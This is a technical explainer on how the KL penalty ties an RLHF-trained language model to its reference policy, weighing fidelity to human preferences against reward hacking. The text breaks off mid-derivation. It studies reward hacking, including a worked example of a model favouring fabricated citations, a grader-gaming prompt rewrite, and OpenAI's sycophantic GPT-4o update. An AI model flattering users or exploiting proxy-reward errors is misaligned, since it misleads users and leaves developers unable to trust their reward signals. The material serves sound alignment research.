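# How far to tie a language model to its reference policy: fidelity to preferences against vulnerability to reward hacking

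## How preference training ties a model to a reference

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Developers usually make an assistant by training such a model to predict a very large body of text, fine-tuning it on demonstrations of good answers, and then training it further on human judgements about which of several answers is better. This last stage is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

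In preference training, the developer usually keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage and penalises the model in training for drifting away from it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here are answers, so the frozen copy is called the reference policy. The developer also chooses how heavily to weight the penalty. Increasing the weight lowers hacking vulnerability, meaning how much real quality the model can lose when training exploits errors in the score it maximises, but it also lowers alignment fidelity, meaning how closely the trained model's behaviour matches the preferences in the data.

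### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed in early trials that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training. Having labellers rank several answers at once makes pairs cheaper to collect. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

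Turning pairs into a score takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

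To learn the rewards, developers take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train this reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so the score has no meaningful zero.

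The result is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, the quality the developers care about. It is imperfect partly because labellers disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. Random disagreement does limited harm, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for it and its effect averages out with more data.

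Systematic error is worse. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' habits well, but those habits were a poor guide to the quality of a summary.

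The reward model's remaining weakness is the limited coverage of its training data, which is why preference training ties the language model to the reference policy. Most of the answers that people compare come from the reference policy or something close to it. For very different answers, the reward model is extrapolating, and nobody has checked whether its scores are right.

Rewards can also come from checkable answers, for example when a program compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs tests on code. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges these rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones.

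### Measuring the drift in nats

A penalty on drift needs a measure of drift. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

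The divergence is large when the model puts a lot of probability where the reference policy put very little. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each probability ½. If training shifts the model to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the model becomes certain of A, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum possible from an even two-way split. If the reference policy had instead given A a probability of only 1%, the divergence for a model certain of A would be log 100, about 4.6 nats.

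People in the field often call KL divergence a distance, but it is not a true one, because swapping the two distributions changes its value. In the 90/10 example, the swap gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. RLHF normally uses the version above, which is easy to estimate because it averages over the trained model's own answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes sampling an answer from the model and subtracting its log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the model. The average of this difference over many samples estimates the KL divergence.

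### The objective and its exact optimum

Preference training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected proxy reward of answers drawn from π. The number β is the regularisation strength, and a larger β ties the model more tightly to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and to keep the model in the range where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent in their story-continuation tasks, where they had asked labellers to judge only the style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries and gave the first two of these reasons for the penalty.

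This objective has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra produce. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The KL divergence is itself an average over answers drawn from π, so the two terms combine into one average:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ].

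The inner denominator looks like a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z · π_β(y) for the denominator gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π and π_β are the same distribution. So π_β, the tilted policy, is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(proxy reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it this way, and Zhao reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

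In the two-answer example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The table gives the tilted policy's probability of A and its divergence from the reference, first for a reference policy that gives A a 50% chance and then for one that gives A a 1% chance.

| β | P(A), reference 50% | KL (nats) | P(A), reference 1% | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.001 | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
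| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.33 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.65 | 60.0% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.69 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every answer, so the tilted policy becomes the reference policy and the preference data has no effect. As β shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest proxy reward, however rare it was under the reference policy. Answers to which the reference policy gives exactly zero probability are excluded, since no multiplier can raise them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls the zero-β outcome distribution collapse and stresses that it would happen even with a perfect reward. A model that always gives the single best-scoring continuation has lost its variety whether or not the score was right. With an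 imperfect reward, true reward also tends to rise and then fall as the tie loosens.

A β of 0.1 means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β enters the tilted policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's answers, but other teams fix only the mean. The tilted policy is also where training would end up with unlimited time and a flexible enough network, so a real run may stop well short of it. When Ziegler's team compared their trained policies with the estimated optimum on a task with a known reward, they found a significant gap after two million training samples, and longer training closed most of it.

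### Three readings of β

β can be read most directly as the minimum proxy reward that each additional nat of divergence from the reference must add to be worthwhile. At the tilted policy, the last small step away from the reference adds exactly β units of proxy reward per nat. A developer who trusts the reward model can set β low.

β also appears when the developer instead fixes a KL budget K and maximises expected proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. Here β is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, which is the rate at which the maximum expected proxy reward rises as K grows. As long as the budget is small enough to bind, each K corresponds to one β, and the constrained and penalised problems have the same tilted policy as their solution.

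The equivalence is exact in theory but only approximate in training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during the run, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, when they use a penalty at all.

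Korbak and colleagues offer the third reading, in which preference training is a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the state of belief before any evidence about what people want. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior that combines the two. Here β works as a temperature. Raising it flattens the evidence so that the prior dominates, and lowering it sharpens the evidence until the prior hardly matters. This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, because without it there is no prior and maximisation leads to collapse. But Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as β, and that a reward model is always a proxy. A Bayesian update on faulty evidence gives a faulty posterior, and the formula contains no separate term for how reliable the evidence is. β therefore has to account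 for reliability as well, with one value for every prompt and every answer.

### The same tie without a reward model, or without training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. It uses the tilted-policy formula backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, then taking logarithms and rearranging recovers that reward:

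r(x, y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z.

The term with Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. It cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ] ).

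Minimising the training loss raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the reference policy. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

β now converts changes in probability into strength of preference. Suppose people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. To fit that, the model must change the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is about 7. At their default of 0.1 it is about 22,000. The same mild preference thus justifies a far larger departure under the looser tie.

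DPO also ties the model to its reference policy less tightly than the formula suggests. Training never measures the KL divergence on the model's own answers; it compares the model with the reference only on answers in the data set. Most pairs also carry a single label, so a 73% preference appears in the data as a win for one answer. On such data the loss can keep falling as the gap between the two answers widens, a tendency Zhao notes when labels separate the answers almost perfectly. The loss then does not limit the model's divergence from the reference to any particular number of nats.

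Best-of-n involves no training at all. The developer draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest. This too is a tie to the reference, because every answer it can return is one that the reference policy produced, and n plays the part of an inverse β. For years researchers, Stiennon's team among them, took the resulting divergence to be exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound:

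KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

Their counterexample has two equally likely answers. Best-of-n misses the better answer only if all n draws miss it, so it returns that answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value increases without limit. This upper bound is nearly exact when no single answer is likely enough to appear twice among the n draws, a condition that long free-form answers usually meet but one-word answers do not.

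Best-of-n keeps the policy close to its reference at any practical n, because the bound grows with the logarithm of n. The divergence is at most 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed for cheerful text would take at least about 60,000 draws per answer.

### Clipping ties each update to the one before

A second restraint, clipping, is often used alongside the KL penalty, and the two are easy to confuse. Many RLHF systems maximise J with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model. For each token, PPO calculates the ratio of its probability under the adjusted model to its probability under the model that generated the answer. Clipping removes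 any gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Clipping therefore limits change relative to the policy of the previous round, so its reference point moves as training proceeds. With ε at 0.2, a token's probability can rise by a permitted 20% in each of ten rounds and end up about six times as high. The KL penalty uses a fixed reference, so it reflects the drift accumulated over the whole run. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues write that the penalty against the initial model is meant to limit reward hacking, while clipping against the current model is meant to keep updates stable. They add that researchers have paid little attention to how the two interact. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models drop the reference penalty and restrain only the drift from the policy that generated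 the samples. This keeps updates steady, but no term in the objective limits how far the model ends up from its starting point.

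## What counts as fidelity and what counts as hacking

Researchers measure fidelity to preferences and vulnerability to reward hacking in several ways, and these can give conflicting results. Raising β can improve a model on one measure of fidelity and worsen it on another. A proxy reward can also seem very inaccurate even when training on it has not made the model worse.

### Four things a model can be close to

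A trained model can be close to the reference policy, to the learned reward, to the labellers' preferences, including where they disagree, or to what people would want on reflection.

| Closeness to | Usual measure | Effect of a larger β |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy | KL divergence in nats | Always closer |
| The learned reward | Average proxy reward | Always lower |
| The labellers' preferences, disagreements included | Match between how often the model gives each answer and how often labellers choose it | Depends on the prompt; often closer at first, then further away |
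| What people want on reflection | True reward, from a stronger reward model, experts or long-term outcomes | With a flawed proxy, often better at first, then worse |

The first two effects follow from the formula for the tilted policy. As λ = 1/β grows, expected proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, and KL divergence rises at λ times that rate. Variance is never negative, so loosening the tie never lowers either. This holds for any proxy, even a worthless one, so a rising proxy reward is not evidence that the model is improving.

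Developers often also report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the reference policy's. Win rate measures agreement with the judges' average preference but not how divided the judges were, so a model can raise it by ignoring a minority.

### How one score absorbs disagreement

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the preferences of labellers who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It shows that Bradley–Terry training amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to a randomly chosen competing answer.

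The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to score each answer freely. At the minimum of the training loss, every answer y then satisfies

average over competitors z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

This can produce a winner that most labellers would not choose. Suppose 55% of labellers rank answer A above C and C above B, while 45% rank C above B and B above A. A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so it averages 55%. But C averages 72.5%, with 45% against A and 100% against B, so the reward model ranks C first. Halpern and colleagues describe such winners as broadly acceptable compromises, and repeat the classic complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

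The result also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample and how they process the labels, both of which are settled before anyone chooses β. Without B in the comparisons, A would come first. A also comes first if the developer replaces the individual labels with the majority's choice before training, as many do, because the rule then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

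The Borda count also explains the weakness of win rate. If the competing answers come from the reference policy, an answer's Borda score is its win rate over the reference, so a model gets the highest win rate by always giving the top-scoring answer. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and 80% of labellers prefer the first. Counting identical answers as half a win, a model that always gives the first answer has a win rate of 65%, while one that gives it 80% of the time, in line with the labellers, has a win rate of 59%.

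### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, a 51% majority is enough to cause this, because a model that only maximises reward always gives the top-scoring answer.

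A KL penalty softens this but does not in general restore the 51/49 split. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers A to B and the reward model has learned this share exactly. The tilted policy's odds of giving A rather than B are then

(reference policy's odds) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. The table applies it to an 80/20 preference for A with three reference policies.

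| β | P(A), reference 50% | P(A), reference 10% | P(A), reference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.5% | 11.3% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 18.2% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.8% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 64.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the reference policy gives A 50%, β = 1 reproduces the labellers' split. When it gives A only 10%, β must be about 0.39. When it gives A 90%, no positive β works, because A's share is already too high and lowering β raises it further. A single β therefore cannot match the labellers on every prompt. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, where the majority's choice gets nearly all the probability. Their calculation uses rewards on the scale that Bradley–Terry training produces, so it does not apply directly when teams rescale rewards first.

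Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the reference policy's leanings pass into the trained model even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. They drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If they are right, some of the imbalance reflects the length of the wording and is weak evidence of how often the model expresses each view.

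Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), which reproduces the choice shares in the reward model. On OPT-1.3B, their first version produced unreadable text with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training. They therefore brought the reference policy back as a check on answers to which it assigns very low probability. The revised method reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These figures measure the match to the reward model's preferences, so they reflect human preferences only as well as the reward model does.

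Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts, each with its own weight. One part rewards variety and the other keeps answers plausible under the reference policy. In theory, when the variety weight is 1, each view gets its proportional share, apart from the reference policy's leanings. In their experiments, however, a weight between 1 and the usual setting worked best. They suggest that noise may be one reason. Labellers of their training data disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which a model can filter out by favouring the majority.

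Whether collapse is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 20% of labellers misread a sum, nobody wants the wrong total in one answer out of five, but if 20% hold a different view on how to reduce inequality, dropping that view is a loss. The labels look the same in both cases. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to tell the two cases apart by asking participants in Malaysia which answers were acceptable as well as which was best. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority accepted more than one answer. With only 20 participants the exact share is unreliable, but the result suggests that choosing a single winner often discards answers most people would have been happy with.

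### When following the feedback is the fault

A model could match every label and still not do what people want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists what a comparison leaves out, including the labeller's reasons, the strength of the preference, and whether the labeller was thinking of personal taste or the public good. The reward model infers strength from how often labellers prefer a response, so a mild preference that 90% of people share produces a larger reward gap than a 60/40 split in which the minority cares a great deal. Lambert adds in *Over Optimization* that labellers working in a controlled setting are stand-ins for the people who will use the model.

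In April 2025 OpenAI ran into this problem with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

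In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

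Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations were generally positive, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This update was faithful by most of the usual measures, because it followed the ratings and users in the trials liked it. But while the expert testers judged it by a different standard, the trials relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so they were likely to share its errors.

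One could object that users liked the model and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI answered that it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, and that its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. That position is defensible, but it requires someone to decide what counts as true reward without relying on the ratings alone. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would make the feedback a better but still imperfect proxy for true reward.

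The episode is weaker evidence about β. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own early assessment, OpenAI made several changes at once, and it did not say how tightly it had tied the model to a reference. The mistake was in the reward. Because β limits good and bad changes alike, a larger β would probably have reduced both the flattery and whatever else the update had taught the model.

### Hacking as a reversed ranking

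Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J for a policy's expected reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no two policies in the set are like this, the pair is unhackable.

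Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

The second proxy also fails, however, if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

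Language models also sample their answers at random, so they have the same problem. For a single prompt, expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. Setting aside rewards that are the same for every answer, some small shift in the probabilities will therefore raise expected proxy reward and lower expected true reward, unless the proxy equals the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with many steps. If a policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set of policies being considered, any unhackable proxy that distinguishes between policies in that set must rank them exactly as the true reward does.

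A KL budget K, however small, also lets the policy move a little in every direction. Tightening the tie to the reference policy therefore never makes a flawed proxy unhackable in this sense, although it does limit how much true reward can be lost.

The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in that result. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy and a true reward that both distinguish between them must either agree or rank them in opposite orders, and in the second case the proxy is hackable. A developer who picks from a dozen saved versions of a model is choosing from a finite set, but the finite-set result guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the developer's own proxy may not be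 unhackable.

The tilted policies for one proxy form another narrow set, a single curve that starts at the reference policy and moves away from it as β decreases. Proxy reward rises along the whole curve, so the proxy is hackable on this set exactly when there is overoptimisation, meaning that true reward falls somewhere along the curve.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot would never learn to do that. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

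### Hacking as a fall below the reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition under which almost every proxy fails is of little use to a designer. They also want to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward will do harm, but no one would call that reward hacking.

Both parts of their definition depend on a reference policy. First, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Second, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy is hackable if this happens when a policy maximises it.

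In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars are meant to reduce everyone's travel time, with average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, travel time falls as average speed rises. But cars trained to optimise the proxy learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered this to a median of 9.16 across five runs. They did not train on the larger model directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. Based on their definition, they also propose replacing the KL penalty with one that uses a different divergence.

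A small example shows where the definitions differ. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 50% of the time, a dull one 49% and a flattering falsehood 1%. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0 and −1, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The proxy is wrong only for the falsehood, which is so rare that the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy is still 0.83.

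| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Tilted, β = 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Tilted, β = 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 1.98 | 1.51 | −0.04 | 1.55 |

Between β = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls, so the proxy is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The policy at β = 0.4 still has a higher true reward than the reference, so it does not count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the policy at β = 0.25 does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the Laidlaw definition less strict. Which definition to use depends on the decision. The reference policy's true reward of 0.49 is the right comparison for judging whether the training was worth doing at all, while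 the 0.70 at β = 0.7 is the better one for choosing β.

Both definitions take the true reward as given. OpenAI judged the April update to GPT-4o to be worse than the version it replaced, which fits the pattern of hacking, but users in the trials considered it an improvement.

### Vulnerability, damage and the gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes among the worst error available to a training method, the error a particular run encounters, and the true reward that run loses. Vulnerability depends on the proxy and the policies training can reach, whereas damage is what happened to one model. In the example above, the policy at β = 0.7 has suffered no damage, but the proxy is still vulnerable because the policy that maximizes it gives the falsehood every time and earns a true reward of −1. A later round of training with a looser tie to the reference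 policy could therefore cause damage.

Vulnerability is harder to measure because it concerns answers the model does not yet give. A correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured under the reference policy, helps little. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, search for the worst true reward among all those with a given correlation with the proxy. They find no limit to how bad the true reward could be for behaviour the reference policy never produces.

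Damage is a fall in true reward, but many researchers instead track the gap, which is proxy reward minus true reward. The two are easy to confuse because they often grow together, as in the table. Wahi separates them with a proxy that is wrong by a constant, such as one that scores every answer 10 points too high. The gap is then 10 for every policy, which looks bad. But the extra points cancel out of the tilted policy, best-of-n picks the same answers, and training on the proxy gives the same model as training on the true reward.

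Both definitions of hacking pass this test. Adding the constant never changes which of two policies ranks higher, so the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the correlation is 1, and the policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the true reward. But a learned reward has no meaningful zero, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Such shifts can lower Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation across prompts without changing the trained model.

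Subtracting the reference policy's gap removes the constant, and Wahi suggests reporting this difference too. The subtraction does not correct errors of scale. If the proxy is exactly twice the true reward, the gap widens whenever the model gets better. The gap is therefore meaningful only if both rewards are on a common scale. This is worth checking in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), where the main measure is the area under a curve of such a gap.

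A widening gap between proxy and true reward can still reveal a problem when true reward does not fall. Wahi reports a case in which an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for a defect-finding model, and another model graded its explanations. One rewrite adopted words that the grader tended to score highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision with which the system identified defects did not change. Because true reward did not fall, this is not hacking by either definition, but anyone relying on the grader would have thought the system had improved enormously.

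## Why true quality rises and then falls as the tie is loosened

As a developer loosens the tie to the reference policy, proxy reward always rises. True reward often rises at first and then falls. The tilted-policy formula can produce this rise and fall by itself, and an example with only three possible answers shows how.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a medical question. The language model can give an evasive answer, a sound answer, or a fabricated answer that supports a wrong claim with invented citations. The reward model scores the evasive and sound answers correctly. But citations correlated with quality in its training data, so it gives the fabricated answer the highest score.

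| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

The next table gives the tilted policy at several values of β. Its last column gives the true reward at the same β if the proxy were perfect.

| β | Evasive | Sound | Fabricated | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward, perfect proxy |
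|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 47.5% | 52.1% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 25.7% | 71.2% | 3.1% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 5.80 | 2.75 | −1.64 | 0.97 |

Loosening the tie as far as β = 0.7 mainly replaces evasive answers with sound ones. The fabricated answer's share grows about thirtyfold, faster than any other, but from so low a base that it lowers true reward by only 0.06. As β falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the evasive answer's share drops another 10 percentage points, and 7 of those points go to the fabricated answer. Below 0.5, the fabricated answer takes probability from the sound one as well. True reward peaks at almost exactly β = 0.7, and below about 0.44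 the trained model is worse than the reference policy.

To see what the error does, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The tilted policy then splits into factors:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β) / Z.

Without the factor exp(error/β), this would be the policy trained on the true reward. In the example, the error is 5 for the fabricated answer and 0 for the others, so the factor multiplies the fabricated answer's odds by about 150 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.5 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.25.

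In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula, containing the same factor, for the true reward lost by training on a proxy. The weight on the error grows exponentially as β falls. They conclude that the loss does too, but it levels off if rewards are bounded. In the example, the loss is 0.03 at β = 1, 0.29 at β = 0.5 and 2.61 at β = 0.25, and it cannot exceed 3, the difference in true reward between the best and worst answers.

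The rarity of a bad answer under the reference policy gives less protection than one might expect, because β is in an exponent. The fabricated answer becomes more likely than the sound one once β falls to 0.33. If the reference policy gave the fabricated answer ten times less often, this would still happen at β = 0.24.

### When loosening helps at all

Write λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a looser tie. The logarithm of an answer's probability under the tilted policy is log π_ref(y) + λ · proxy(y) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expected proxy reward. Each probability therefore changes at the rate

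dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) · ( proxy(y) − E[proxy] ).

Answers that score above the current average gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over all answers gives

dE[true]/dλ = Cov(true, proxy),

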